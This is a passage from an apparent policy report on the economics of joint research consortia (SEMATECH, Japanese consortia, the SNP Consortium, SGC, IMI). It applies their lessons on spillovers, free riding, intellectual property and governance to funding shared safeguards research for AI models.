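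x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they set research jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second formula is the first with 1 + β in place of 2 − β. The two terms are equal when β is one half, so joint research raises effort only when β is above one half.

Suppose that a is 60, A is 50, b is 1 and γ is 2. With the spillover β at 0.8, each firm does 10 × 1.2 / (9 − 1.2 × 1.8), or 1.75, units of research when the firms act separately, and 10 × 1.8 / (9 − 1.8²), or 3.13, when they act jointly. The table also covers a low spillover, and firms that agree on their sales as well as their research.

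| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 2.63 | 8.77 | 1.75 | 8.77 |
| Joint research | 1.59 | 7.94 | 3.13 | 10.42 |
| Joint research and joint sales | 1.83 | 6.10 | 3.78 | 8.40 |

(The two outputs for separate research match only because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half.)

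With a high spillover, joint research also benefits buyers, since the price falls from 51.2 to 49.6. With a low one, each firm's research mainly hurts the other, so they agree to do less and buyers pay more. Each firm's profit rises in both cases, from 16.2 to 17.4 with the high spillover and from 12.3 to 13.2 with the low one, so firms may be as pleased with a consortium that reduces research as with one that increases it.

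Firms that also stop competing for customers do even more research when spillovers are high, because they keep more of the gains, but they sell less. This supports the usual legal compromise of letting rivals research together while making them compete for sales. But no private arrangement in the model produces enough research. With the low spillover, the best amount of research for firms and buyers together would be 4.69 per firm, nearly twice what firms do separately and three times what they do jointly. The shortfall is greater with the high spillover.

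### Sharing results without sharing the bill

An agreement to do more research has to be binding. Suppose the two firms with a spillover of 0.8 have each promised to do 3.13. If one firm secretly cuts its research to 1.88, it earns 18.7 instead of 17.4, because it still benefits from its partner's work. The partner then earns 14.8, less than the 16.2 it would have earned with no agreement.

Sharing results while leaving each firm to decide what to spend is riskier still. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that the spillover depends partly on the contract, and could reach 1 if the firms merged their laboratories and communicated perfectly. Suppose two firms start with a spillover of 0.2 and agree to share everything, but still set their own budgets. Each then cuts its research from 2.63 to 1.43, and costs per unit fall by 2.86 instead of 3.16, despite the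 full sharing. Profits still rise because both firms spend much less. If the firms also set their budgets jointly, each raises its research to 4 and costs per unit fall by 8.

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, similarly found that, for any number of firms, an agreement to license discoveries to each other without royalties reduces innovation. In Katz's model, cooperation across a whole industry tends to be beneficial when the research is basic, when results would spill over anyway, and when the firms don't compete too fiercely for customers.

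Developers of open-weight models have so far mostly shared results but not costs. Anyone can use a published filter without having to help pay for the next one.

### SEMATECH and its members' budgets

Members of SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium, paid fixed dues for joint research and kept competing through their own laboratories, so the consortium fits neither version of the model exactly. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether membership raised or lowered chipmakers' total research spending, including their dues.

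They considered two explanations of what the consortium was for. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members bind themselves to fund research that benefits their rivals too, which none would fund alone. Their total spending should then rise, by at most the 1% of chip sales that they paid in dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the consortium does once what each member would otherwise have done separately, so total spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow express this as

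effective research = own research + θ × the consortium's budget

where θ is how much of its own research a member can replace with each dollar the consortium spends. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of their sales and the government matches it, the budget is 28% of one member's sales. With θ at 0.1, a member could cut its own research by 2.8% of sales. After paying its dues it would be spending 1.8% of sales less in total, and learning just as much.

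The data came from Compustat, a database of company accounts. They consisted of 689 yearly records from 71 American firms whose main business was semiconductors, covering whichever years between 1970 and 1993 were available for each firm. Only six of the 14 members were included: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Others, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, were presumably left out because they did too much business outside chips.

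SEMATECH members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, but some of them were new firms, which may have been more research-minded than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression to estimate how much a firm's research spending, as a share of sales, differed in years when it belonged to SEMATECH. The regression controlled for the firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide ups and downs.

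Membership was associated with a fall of between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. At a typical fall of 1.4 points, the six members would have spent about $2.5 billion on research in 1991 without SEMATECH, rather than the $2.2 billion they did spend. The saving of roughly $300 million was larger than the consortium's annual budget of $200 million.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members how SEMATECH had affected their spending. Of the five that replied, two said it had let them spend less and three said it had made no difference to their total. Intel estimated that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, while its dues were about $17 million a year.

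The study found no clear effect on investment or productivity. Members' profits improved relative to other firms', but Irwin and Klenow were wary of crediting SEMATECH with the industry's recovery. The dollar had also fallen, the United States had made a chip trade agreement with Japan, and memory chips, where Japanese firms were strongest, had become less important.

The two hypotheses have opposite implications for public funding. If SEMATECH was a commitment, firms had good reason to stay out and let others pay, and any member could leave with two years' notice. In that case, the subsidy and perks such as early access to new equipment held the group together, and the subsidy also paid for benefits to outside firms. If SEMATECH was a way of sharing costs, it saved its members money, and they should have been glad to fund it themselves. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured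 sharing, which in their view gives no reason for a subsidy, although they recognised that a consortium could do both.

### The reassessment

In 2003 the National Academies published a reassessment by Flamm and Wang that leaves the estimate much weaker. Using the original data and a later version of the same software, they couldn't reproduce many of the results. In the published table, the results for research as a share of sales were swapped with those for research as a share of assets. One of the two corrected estimates for the full period was a fall of about 0.01 points, instead of 1.04. The other, which gave more weight to large firms, was still a fall of 1.53.

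The comparison group was also a poor match for the members. All six members made a broad range of chips, but only five of the 65 non-members did. Ten of the others designed chips without making them, and twelve had no direct part in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad producers, they still tended to find a fall, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect.

Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The estimates ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which firms they included and how they did the calculation. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that the model behind all these estimates didn't fit the industry well.

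Their more interesting objection is that even a reliable estimate couldn't have settled the argument about subsidies, because a fall in spending doesn't show that members were only sharing costs. In the two-firm model, a binding commitment to joint research also reduces spending if the spillover is below one half.

Sharing can also increase research spending. The consortium's research might have made members' own research more worthwhile, rather than replacing it as Irwin and Klenow assumed. Suppose a new kind of chip needs preliminary work costing 30, after which each of two firms must spend 20 on its own version and would earn 45 from it. Alone, each firm would lose 5, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 35 and gains 10, and total research spending rises from zero to 70. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that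 run joint and private research side by side, and finds that the two reinforce each other.

Cost-sharing can sometimes deserve a subsidy. Flamm and Wang cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that an inventor with a perfect patent may still do too little research, because the inventor can't charge each user exactly what the invention is worth to them.

Some evidence also suggests that outsiders gained. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made chips and built computers or other systems from them gained strongly, while specialist chipmakers gained little. Some non-members seemed to benefit too, as one would expect if the research spilled over.

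The case for or against subsidizing safeguards research therefore can't rest on the SEMATECH estimates. The most useful finding is that members' own spending may fall when a consortium starts, in which case its budget overstates how much money it has added. That fall isn't necessarily bad, because the public loses nothing if two developers stop each building the same filter.

### Japan's consortia

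In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government had sponsored between 1980 and 1992 to see which kinds work best. To measure results, they matched each consortium's goals to patent categories, with help from the Japanese Patent Office, and counted the patents its members took out in those categories before, during and after the project. They did the same for similar firms that hadn't joined.

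In Branstetter and Sakakibara's first comparison, consortium members took out about 60% more patents in the chosen field than outsiders in the year the consortium began, even after allowing for their earlier record. Joint research could hardly have produced results so quickly, so much of the gap probably reflects which firms joined. When the researchers allowed for permanent differences between firms in each field, the benefit fell to about 5%, measured by American patents, which Japanese firms tended to seek only for their better ideas.

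The benefit also levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were coming to an end, and then grew again. Before 1990, the government usually required patents from joint research to go to the consortium rather than to the firm that made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back useful ideas until the project was over. A consortium member can free ride by keeping its best work to itself, even if it pays its full share.

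Consortia did best when their members worked on similar technology. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this similarity by comparing how firms' patents were spread across fields, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix). For example, a firm with eight patents in lasers and two in batteries has a closeness of 0.94 to a firm with six in lasers and four in batteries, but only 0.35 to a firm with one and nine. Close firms can presumably make more use of each other's results. In one of the main comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with about 14% more American patents.

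Competition seemed to have the opposite effect. Results were worse when members competed in more of the same product markets, by about 8% for a typical difference in overlap. This fits the theory but is less certain than the finding about technology, because it lost statistical significance in the strictest test and changed sign in a smaller sample.

For that smaller sample, Branstetter and Sakakibara also had research managers' answers to a survey about how the consortia were run. Consortia that did more basic research had better results. A central laboratory and tight control made no clear difference. Across the study as a whole, the size of the budget didn't matter much either. They take this to mean that a consortium's design matters more than its money, although they acknowledge that they could measure each firm's spending only roughly, which could hide a real effect.

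### When the research doesn't raise profits

Spillovers from research on safeguards are probably high. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that economists regularly find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets. Once a filter's inventors have published it, β is close to 1. In the two-firm model, that would be a strong argument for joint research.

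But the research in that model lowers costs, as did most of SEMATECH's work, so a firm that succeeds sells more. A developer that learns to make its AI model resist tampering may gain no customers, and may lose some if the safeguard makes the model worse.

A small change to the model shows what difference this makes. Suppose each unit of safeguards research is worth v to the developer that does it, perhaps because it reduces the risk of a lawsuit, and βv to its rival. Neither wins customers from the other. If research costs γx²/2 as before, each developer does

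separately: x = v / γ

jointly: x = (1 + β)v / γ

Firms now do more research jointly than separately whenever there is any spillover, which favors a consortium. Spillover no longer has to exceed one half, because that threshold came from firms taking each other's customers.

Researching together may change little. If v is 2, β is 0.8 and γ is 2, each developer does 1 unit separately and 1.8 jointly. If each unit is also worth 20 to the public, the best amount would be 11.8. The developers no longer free ride on each other, but they still do less than a sixth of that amount. As in the earlier example of five developers, a body that serves only its members has no reason to count the public's benefit. If v is zero or negative, the developers do no research either way.

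This undermines the main policy conclusion that Irwin and Klenow drew. If chipmakers joined SEMATECH only to save money, one could argue that they would have joined without a subsidy. Developers that pool their work on safeguards might also save money, but they would fund only as much as suits them. The case for public money rests on the benefits to people outside the industry, so it holds whether the developers are committing themselves or merely sharing costs.

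It also makes members' willingness to pay a poor test of a programme's value. SEMATECH's members showed they valued its work by continuing to pay without federal money, but developers might drop a safeguards programme that greatly benefits the public. They might also keep paying for a useless one because membership looks responsible.

### When rivals would prefer not to find an answer

Joint research on safeguards could even reduce effort, because a safeguard that one developer finds can become an expensive obligation for the others. If each unit of research is worth 2 to the developer that does it but costs its rival 1.5, each developer does 1 unit when they work separately and only 0.25 when they work together.

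*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their computing between performance and safety. When they don't bear the full risk, they may shift computing towards performance to be first. In the model, subsidies that bring rivals closer together can backfire where safety greatly reduces performance, because closer rivals put less into safety. A consortium might unintentionally have a similar effect if its members spend what they save on making their models more capable.

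Carmakers researched pollution controls together, although such equipment benefits the public more than the buyer. The American government had encouraged this cooperation, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the cooperation to hold the technology back since as early as 1953. The complaint accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

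The companies settled without a trial or any admission, so the suit doesn't establish that joint research slowed anything down. In a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they weren't trying to prove any specific delay.

Firmer evidence comes from Europe, where the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager said the German carmakers could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required but had colluded to limit the use of that technology. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that they held frequent technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, where they agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. To outsiders, these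 agreements would have looked much like ordinary technical cooperation.

AI developers could do the same with a shared standard for tamper resistance. They might set it at a level they can all already meet, and each could then stop trying to do better. This is a much bigger worry with a consortium that decides how much protection is enough than with one that publishes methods and attacks.

In the United States, carmakers' original settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) expressly allowed lawful joint research on these devices but still banned agreements to delay installing them.

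### Where the older evidence still applies

Some safeguards, such as protection against accidental tampering, can raise profits, and the original model needs little change to cover them. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. Unsafe behaviour by the chatbot costs the agencies money, so they will either train the chatbot themselves to be safer or pay its provider to do so. In Tsoy's model, this happens even though the provider faces no lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

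The original model also applies if a government makes safeguards compulsory. A developer's cost A then includes the safeguard, and research that makes protection cheaper lowers A like any other improvement. Developers would compete to comply most cheaply, so the threshold of one half would apply again. The spillover from a published filter is well above one half, so joint research should increase effort. If developers kept their filters secret, working together under the same rule could lead them to do less research.

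Contributions need to be binding whether the research makes money or prevents harm, because sharing results alone still leaves each developer waiting for the others to pay. SEMATECH fixed its dues in advance, and a safeguards consortium would have to do something similar. Its members might also need to promise not to cut their existing work on safeguards, since a developer that regards safeguards as a cost may cut work that nobody else is doing. Chipmakers, by contrast, could safely cut duplicated research because they still needed to make good chips.

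Two of the Japanese findings probably carry over. Developers of large language models use similar methods, so they should be able to learn a lot from one another, whether or not profit is involved. They also compete for many of the same customers, but that matters less if customers don't choose a model for its resistance to tampering. The finding on basic research would favour studying why filtering works over maintaining lists of hazardous terms. But it is a poor guide to whether maintenance is worth paying for, because nobody patents updated lists.

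The 5% gain in patents can't be used to predict how much joint research would improve safeguards, because the Japanese firms were looking for things they could sell and the government paid part of the cost. Their habit of holding back good ideas is more relevant, since a developer could likewise contribute money and staff to a joint programme without disclosing a cheap attack on its own model.

The Japanese finding about budgets is the least likely to carry over to research on tamper resistance. Those consortia brought together companies that had large laboratories and could often pay to pursue a promising result themselves. Academics and charities do much of the published work on tamper resistance, and good design alone wouldn't give them the money to train a very large model.

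## Who owns the results

Japanese companies that had to give their patents to a consortium seem to have held back some good ideas until the consortium ended. Ownership also affects whether companies join. A company has more reason to pay if only members can use the results, because otherwise it can save its money and wait for the others to publish. Yet two well-known drug research consortia gave away all their results, and competing companies still funded the work.

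### The SNP Consortium

Any two people differ in roughly three million of the approximately three billion letters in human DNA. A place where a single letter varies is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. Some SNPs help explain why one patient develops diabetes or responds badly to a drug and another doesn't, so drug companies in the late 1990s wanted a map of them. Morgan (2003), in *The Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Consortium*, recalls that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) expected a first map of 150,000 SNPs to cost about $250 million. Each of GSK's competitors would have needed a map too.

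In 1999, ten competing companies agreed to pay for a single map with the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity where Morgan worked. The Trust helped attract them by contributing $14 million of an estimated $45 million, according to Russo in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*. If the companies split the rest equally, each paid about $3.1 million, just over 1% of what GSK had expected a map to cost.

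The companies had several reasons to publish the data. Morgan says that sharing it only among themselves could have violated American antitrust law. They also hoped to develop drugs that suit patients with particular genes, and these drugs would need an accompanying genetic test. *Genomics in the public domain* reports that the companies expected regulators to approve such tests more easily if any scientist could check the markers behind them.

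But once the data was published, someone could download it, obtain rights over it and sell it back to the companies that had paid for it. The consortium therefore applied for patents on its SNPs in batches, only to establish when it had found them. A patent can cover only something new, so nobody could later claim the same SNPs. Lawyers from each company and the Trust, together with very expensive outside lawyers, took a long time to agree on these terms.

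The consortium released its checked data to members and outsiders at the same time, about every three months at first. Members had a say in the plan of work, which included quality standards strict enough for drug regulators, but outsiders got the same map for free. The project cost $44 million and mapped 1.25 million SNPs by Morgan's count, more than eight times as many as GSK had planned.

GSK's estimate explains why the companies wanted to share the cost, but not why all of them contributed. If one had stayed out, the other nine would have had to find only another $3 million. Perhaps it helped that the group was small enough for everyone to notice if a company stayed out.

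### How the Structural Genomics Consortium began

The SNP Consortium soon inspired another. Edwards (2013), in *How did the SGC get formed?*, traces the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) to 1999, when Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome, later part of GSK, asked people at other drug companies whether they might share the work on protein structures that each company had been doing separately. According to SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, a new structure can cost up to $1 million, but it can shorten the search for a drug by 18 months or more because chemists can use it to design molecules that fit the protein.

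The Wellcome Trust joined the discussions in 2000. It was interested in what newly discovered genes do, and it was helping to build a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays used to find how atoms are arranged in a protein crystal. It wanted research groups nearby that would use the machine. Alan Williamson, a former Merck executive who had helped set up the SNP Consortium, worked on the business plan. The planners decided that the SGC should be a charity and put the protein structures it found in the public domain.

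Edwards, a professor in Toronto, became its first chief executive. In 2003, GSK, the Wellcome Trust and Canadian funders gave it $95 million for laboratories in Oxford and Toronto, according to Donner's *A conversation with Aled Edwards* (2014). It had to produce 350 human protein structures from the funders' list by mid-2007. A third laboratory opened in Stockholm with Swedish money.

A company that kept a structure secret could well have seen somebody else publish it, which would have made secrecy less valuable. *Structural genomics and the organisation of open science* (Sá and Tamtik, 2011) describes a meeting in 2000 at which scientists, funders and drug companies agreed that the field's main purpose was to produce public data. The American government then spent about $341 million over five years on nine centres doing similar work.

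The SGC now commits to releasing its results as quickly as possible and not seeking patents or similar rights over them. In an earlier version of the policy, quoted by the Open Access Tracking Project, the SGC also promised to ask the same of every collaborator. Drug Discovery and Development dates the no-patent policy to 2006, though Donner describes doubts about it from the SGC's first days.

The SGC doesn't file patents, even to block other people's, as the SNP Consortium did. Prompt publication has much the same effect and costs less, since nobody can validly patent something that is already public. A company can still patent a drug it designed using a published structure, and the members are unlikely to want to prevent that.

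Members now pay €5 million over five years. In return they can nominate proteins, work with the SGC on projects, propose people for its board and scientific committees, and place their scientists in its laboratories. A technology company can collaborate on narrower terms for €2 million.

Competitors could learn where a company is looking for its next drug from the proteins it nominates. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, found that the SGC reduces this risk by acting as an intermediary. A company reveals its research problem to the consortium rather than to its rivals. As long as the nominations stay confidential, a published structure doesn't show who asked for it.

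### Why pay for something free?

Edwards told Donner that drug companies were sceptical at first, partly because a donation to the public good would also help their competitors. He conceded "some truth" in this. A company that stays out of the SGC can use every structure it publishes without paying the €5 million.

Edwards replied that a company gets $1 of research for each dollar it spends in its own laboratories, and $10 or more for each dollar it gives the SGC. Members also avoid negotiating with university licensing offices, because there are no rights to divide. Lee (2015), in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery*, estimates that drug companies typically budget hundreds of thousands of dollars to fund and manage a single collaboration, whereas the SGC worked with more than 300 laboratories. In RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural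 Genomics Consortium*, funders also valued the SGC's speed, its reliable results and the chance to explore risky new areas of science cheaply. Because the results aren't patented, companies have "freedom to operate", meaning they can build on the results without anyone's permission.

These are good reasons to want the SGC to exist, but most aren't reasons to pay for it. An outsider has as much freedom to operate as a member. If a member gets $10 of research for $1, an outsider gets nearly all of it for free. Only benefits that a company would lose by not paying count against the free-riding objection.

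One such benefit is influence over priorities. Suppose a company's nominations lead the SGC to solve five proteins that the company would otherwise have had to solve itself. At $1 million each, the saving roughly covers the membership fee, even though everyone else gets the structures too. But Sá and Tamtik put the cost at around $100,000 per protein with mass-production methods, and at that price the SGC would have to solve about 50 such proteins to cover the fee. Members also get the structures they want sooner, which could be worth more than the saving if it means a successful drug arrives earlier.

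The SGC's membership suggests that this is enough for many companies but not all. The SGC's *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, slides from 2010, lists three drug companies among the funders: GSK, Merck and Novartis. There were nine by 2014 and nine again in the 2020 to 2025 phase, but the later nine didn't include GSK or Novartis. Both could still use everything the SGC published. They may have left for other reasons, and new members took their place.

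Outsiders have benefited. The SGC also makes chemical probes, molecules that block one protein so researchers can see what the protein does. Each costs over $2 million to develop, and the SGC gives samples away. One of them, JQ1, acts on a family of proteins called bromodomains. Lee, who worked for the SGC, counted the clinical trials of drugs aimed at this family and found that GSK ran the first, but three small companies ran the next nine.

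Companies could make money from the research without owning the probe, JQ1. According to *Open Science Meets Stem Cells*, they filed more than 100 patents on other molecules that target bromodomains, and JQ1 helped guide the development of many of them. This arrangement works because companies can own a valuable product later.

### Terms that favour members

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, let participants own what they discovered. IMI's policy (2007) divides property into three kinds. "Background" is what a participant already has and brings to the project, "foreground" is what the project is meant to produce, and "sideground" is anything else that participants discover during the project and that isn't needed for it.

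Suppose a university brings a cell culture to a project, and the partners use it to develop a test for liver damage. The culture is background and the test is foreground. If the university's scientists also find a better way to freeze cells, that is sideground. Each belongs to whoever brought it or made it, unless the partners agree otherwise, but others have rights to use the culture and the test:

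| Purpose | Participants | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the project | Free | None |
| Research after the project | Free or on "fair and reasonable" terms, as agreed beforehand | A licence on request, on "fair and reasonable" terms |
| Selling the test itself | By negotiation | By negotiation |

Later researchers have the right to use the culture only as far as the test requires. But research includes a company using the test to develop its own drugs, which could be very profitable.

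Participants also learn about results earlier. Anyone planning to publish has to give the others 30 days' notice, and they can delay publication by up to three months to file a patent. Participants have to make the results public within a year of the project's end. If they don't, and have no good reason, IMI can release the results itself.

In an open letter in September 2010, the League of European Research Universities (LERU) complained that the term "research use" in these rules was too vague and that nobody checked whether companies kept to it. The policy let partners choose between free access and fair payment, but LERU wrote that the agreements nearly always chose free access. The companies' affiliates had the same rights, and the companies didn't want to list their affiliates, so a university couldn't know who might claim rights to its work.

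IMI's access rights also had no time limit. Under the EU's general research rules, partners could request access until a year after a project ended, and then the owner could license its results to a single buyer. Under IMI's rules, another participant could ask at any time, so the owner could never promise anyone exclusivity. Most universities responded by bringing as little background as possible. LERU added that the drug companies' lawyers had refused to negotiate.

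IMI (2010) described its policy as clearly distinct from the EU's general rules, citing the precompetitive nature of its projects. Three years later, LERU (2013) was still asking for changes to the property rules. LERU was defending its members' chance to sell exclusive licences, and a drug company that relies on a test for years has an equally good reason to want permanent access to it. But LERU's account of universities holding back intellectual property they already owned is plausible.

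SEMATECH instead gave its members a head start. According to Irwin and Klenow, its by-laws at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. The rule was meant to discourage free riding, but suppliers lost sales, and both they and the non-members objected fiercely. SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. That year, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers.

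Members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH also dropped its rule of keeping technical knowledge for members for two years before licensing it to other American firms at a nominal price. The three members that left soon afterwards complained about the money going to equipment companies, not about the loss of exclusivity. The others kept paying, so they evidently didn't need a full year's advantage.

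| Consortium | Who owned the results | What a member had that an outsider lacked |
|---|---|---|
| SNP Consortium | Nobody | A say in the plan of work |
| SGC | Nobody | Nominations, joint projects, a role in governance, places for its scientists |
| IMI | Whoever produced them | Free use during the project, easier access afterwards, notice of publications |
| SEMATECH | Suppliers, for most equipment | New machines six to nine months early |

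### What developers might pay for

Giving members a head start over their rivals, as SEMATECH did, would be a bad way to attract them to a safeguards consortium, because it could weaken the protection they are paying to develop. A chipmaker gains when its rivals have to wait for a better machine. But a rival AI developer that has to wait nine months for a better filter may pretrain and release a model without it, and nobody can add the filter to that model later.

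Royalties would also discourage adoption, especially among developers that see little benefit in safeguards. *Donated chemical probes for open science* reports that legal restrictions on compounds significantly reduced their use in later research. This evidence comes from people who work with the SGC and concerns scientists choosing a research tool, so it is only a rough guide to how an AI company would behave. Still, the SGC's partner companies evidently took it seriously, since seven of them each agreed to give away ten of their own compounds.

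Influence over priorities looks more promising. A developer could ask for a filter that works in the languages of its training data, or for one that keeps more of the harmless biology. Meeting such requests would also make the safeguard easier for reluctant developers to adopt. Confidentiality would matter here too, because a developer that asks for help against a particular attack is admitting that the attack works on its model.

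Influence will probably be worth less to AI developers than to drug companies, because the research won't produce anything like a patented drug. It may well be enough to make a developer join if it already intends to filter its data, and perhaps if it needs a safeguard before it can release a model, but it gives other developers little reason to.

### What is too dangerous to publish

Publishing everything would help adoption, but some of this material could also help an attacker. The clearest example is the documents that a filter removes. Attackers have a harder time getting suitable text than computing power, and a consortium that published the removed documents would give them a ready-made training set. DETER uses the same documents to strengthen a model, so developers can't simply delete them.

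The AI Safety Fund set a sensible rule in its 2024 call for biosecurity research. Projects should release their results under open-source licences, but applicants can propose limited access if they justify it by a risk of harm or a threat to privacy. Applicants also had to explain how they would store sensitive data, who could access it, and how they would handle unexpected dangerous findings.

Conscience's *Open Science Policy*, which governs grants for drug development, similarly makes openness the default and requires grantees to justify any exception. But Conscience accepts commercial reasons, such as when nobody would develop a drug without a patent. A safeguards fund has less need for that exception, because a filter doesn't require hundreds of millions of dollars in clinical trials before anyone can use it. If commercial reasons counted, developers could also pass off a useful trade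 secret as a hazard.

### A licence in four parts

A single licence for everything would be either too open for the hazardous material or too strict for the rest. It would be better to treat methods, code, data and test results separately, roughly as follows:

| Part | Default | Justified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Prompt publication, no patents | A short delay to check for hazards |
| Code | An open licence that covers any patents needed to use it | Working attacks on released models |
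| Data | Open access to harmless text and small models | Only developers that can keep hazardous material secure get it |
| Test results | Publication of the score, the kinds of attack and their cost | Secret questions, and results on unreleased models |

The SGC's policy is a good model for methods. Prompt publication would stop anyone else from patenting the same method and charging for it. The consortium could borrow IMI's 30 days' notice before publication, but use it to check for dangerous details instead of patentable ones.

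Most code is easy to share, but attack code needs more care. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they often wait for the maker to fix it before they publish the details. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so waiting protects only future models. The consortium should still announce quickly that a safeguard has failed and how much the attack cost, so that other developers stop relying on it. It could hold back the working code until unprotected models with similar abilities are common, because the attack would then add little to what people can already do.

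Any developer that can store hazardous data safely should be able to get it, whether or not it is a paying member, for no more than the cost of vetting it. If only paying members could use the best classifier, their competitors would release less well-protected models. Chinese developers should be eligible too, although the American government might well object. The licence would require all recipients to use the data only for building and testing safeguards, and forbid them to pass it on.

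Under such a licence, a leak can be punished but not undone. A consortium could reduce the risk by running the classifier itself, but then developers would have to send it their training data, which they guard closely. It is probably more realistic to let developers run the classifier on their own machines and to keep the removed documents in as few places as possible. Material that is already public, like the filter from *Deep Ignorance*, can stay public, because restricting it now would only inconvenience honest users.

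Test results need to include a description of the attacks used, because a score is hard to interpret without one. The consortium can report the kinds of attack and their cost without revealing its secret questions.

IMI's distinction between background and foreground would also be useful. Suppose a developer contributes a private classifier and the consortium builds a better filter around it. Publishing the filter would achieve little if nobody else could use the classifier, so the developer should have to license the classifier for safeguards before work begins. LERU's complaints suggest that the license should define this use narrowly and name everyone entitled to it. Otherwise a competitor might use the classifier to select good biology text for training a more capable model, and developers would contribute as little as the universities did.

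Sideground should belong to whoever finds it. An experiment on filtering might happen to reveal a mix of training data that makes models better at programming, and a developer that had to share it might choose not to take part. Companies that sell safety tests could keep their tests as background too, and charge the consortium a fair price to use them.

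## Who decides, who may join and who sees the results

Someone has to choose the research before there are results to license, and the companies paying for it may prefer to avoid questions that could embarrass them or cost them money. How much this matters depends on who votes on the research programme, who manages the grants and which companies are members.

### Who sets the agenda

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), whose intellectual property rules annoyed European universities, also gave drug companies a large say in what it studied. The European Union and EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation, launched it in 2008 with a budget of €2 billion. The EU provided half in cash, which went to universities, hospitals, small companies and patient groups. The large drug companies received none of this money and matched it mainly in kind, with staff time, laboratory work, compounds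 and data. A second phase, funded the same way, began in 2014 with a budget of about €3.3 billion.

A project usually started when several companies proposed a topic together and said what they would contribute. IMI consulted a scientific committee and representatives of European governments, and its governing board then approved a call for proposals. The European Commission and EFPIA each had half the votes on the board, so either could block a topic. Teams of academics and small companies then competed for the topic, which meant the academics were mostly competing to answer questions that companies had already framed. Independent experts chose the best team, which joined the original companies to write a full proposal.

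A veto does the most harm to work that would benefit the public without earning companies much. In 2020, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Health Advocates reported that the companies had turned down a Commission proposal in 2017 for IMI to help prepare vaccines before an outbreak. IMI replied that infectious disease had been a priority from the start, and it did fund large projects on Ebola. Accepting the proposal might not have brought a coronavirus vaccine any sooner. But members of a safeguards consortium might similarly be happy to fund work on accidental tampering, which their customers care about, while finding reasons to postpone work on deliberate misuse.

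An official evaluation of IMI's second phase recommended that its successor let other industries take an active part alongside drug companies. The successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, brought in trade associations for medical technology and biotechnology. This gave more kinds of companies a say in the agenda but did little to include people outside industry.

Contributions in kind are also hard to value. In IMI's second phase, each company calculated the cost of its contribution using its usual accounting methods, and an outside auditor it had appointed certified the figure. An auditor can confirm that a chemist spent 400 hours on a project, but can't easily tell whether the project needed those hours or whether the company would have done the work anyway.

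AI developers would probably contribute computing, which raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer lends a consortium 100,000 chip-hours that cost it $2 each and rent for $5. The contribution saves the consortium $500,000 but costs the developer only $200,000. A government that matched the higher figure would pay two and a half times as much as the developer. Matching the developer's cost would be fairer, but the developer would then have less reason to offer computing rather than cash.

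Even so, a safeguards consortium should want some contributions in kind, such as a filtered model too large for the consortium to train. IMI's companies similarly contributed compounds and data that nobody else had.

Companies that set their own programme may also choose a small one. Ham and colleagues report that early plans for the American-based consortium on 300 mm wafers called for a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the prospective members settled on $26 million for 18 months, or about $2 million each. Its Japanese counterpart, Selete, was more ambitious, with about $280 million for five years from ten companies.

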